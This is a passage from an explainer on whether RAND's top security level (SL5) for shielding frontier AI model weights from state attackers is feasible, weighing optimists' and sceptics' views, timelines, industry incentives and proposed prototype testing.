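Harris and Harris suggest making attacks on AI infrastructure traceable so that the victim's government can threaten retaliation. That threat might deter a state from destroying a data center, but it is less useful against theft, because a government can't retaliate for copying it hasn't detected.

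The optimists claim less than the sceptics sometimes suggest. Nevo, who worked on RAND's 2024 report, concedes that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a state's most determined effort. The proposal is to develop the tools and buildings now, so that the government or companies can use them if models become vital to national security. Thiergart and colleagues think SL5 is possible by 2028 or 2029, but only if developers immediately start the work that takes years. RAND's claim that secure sites are already feasible covers sites that only run finished models, under heavy restrictions. The claim leaves open whether anyone could train a frontier model at that level of security.

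Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. The definition of SL5 uses the words "could plausibly" without specifying a probability or a time period. If a site has a 10% chance of losing its weights in any one year, the chance over five years is 41%. A sceptic could fairly call that insecure. But weights lose much of their value once better models are widely available, so a developer that needs to protect a model for only a year or two might consider the same site a success.

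Timing also matters, because finished sites are hard to convert and, according to Harris and Harris, a new one can take well over a year to build. IAPS warns that the AI data centers now under construction are not on track to resist advanced state attackers. If developers keep building this way, the sceptics could be right about 2028 even if the engineering was possible.

The remaining obstacle is money and competition. Nevo argues that a company suffers only part of the harm when someone steals or tampers with its model, and that a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. Anthropic cited RAND's view that SL5 is "currently not possible" when it separated what it would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company now argues that some commitments, including those involving RAND's security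 levels, make sense only if its competitors match them. SL5 may therefore be attainable if the industry acts together or a government pays, but unattainable for any company acting alone.

Both camps want to build small prototypes and attack them. Harris and Harris expect some or all of these to fall short of full security, and want funders who can tolerate that. If government teams with zero-days and months to prepare break into every version, the sceptics will have much better evidence than the opinions they rely on now. If the teams repeatedly fail to break into a later version, the optimists will have some support for "plausibly", at least for small sites that don't train models.
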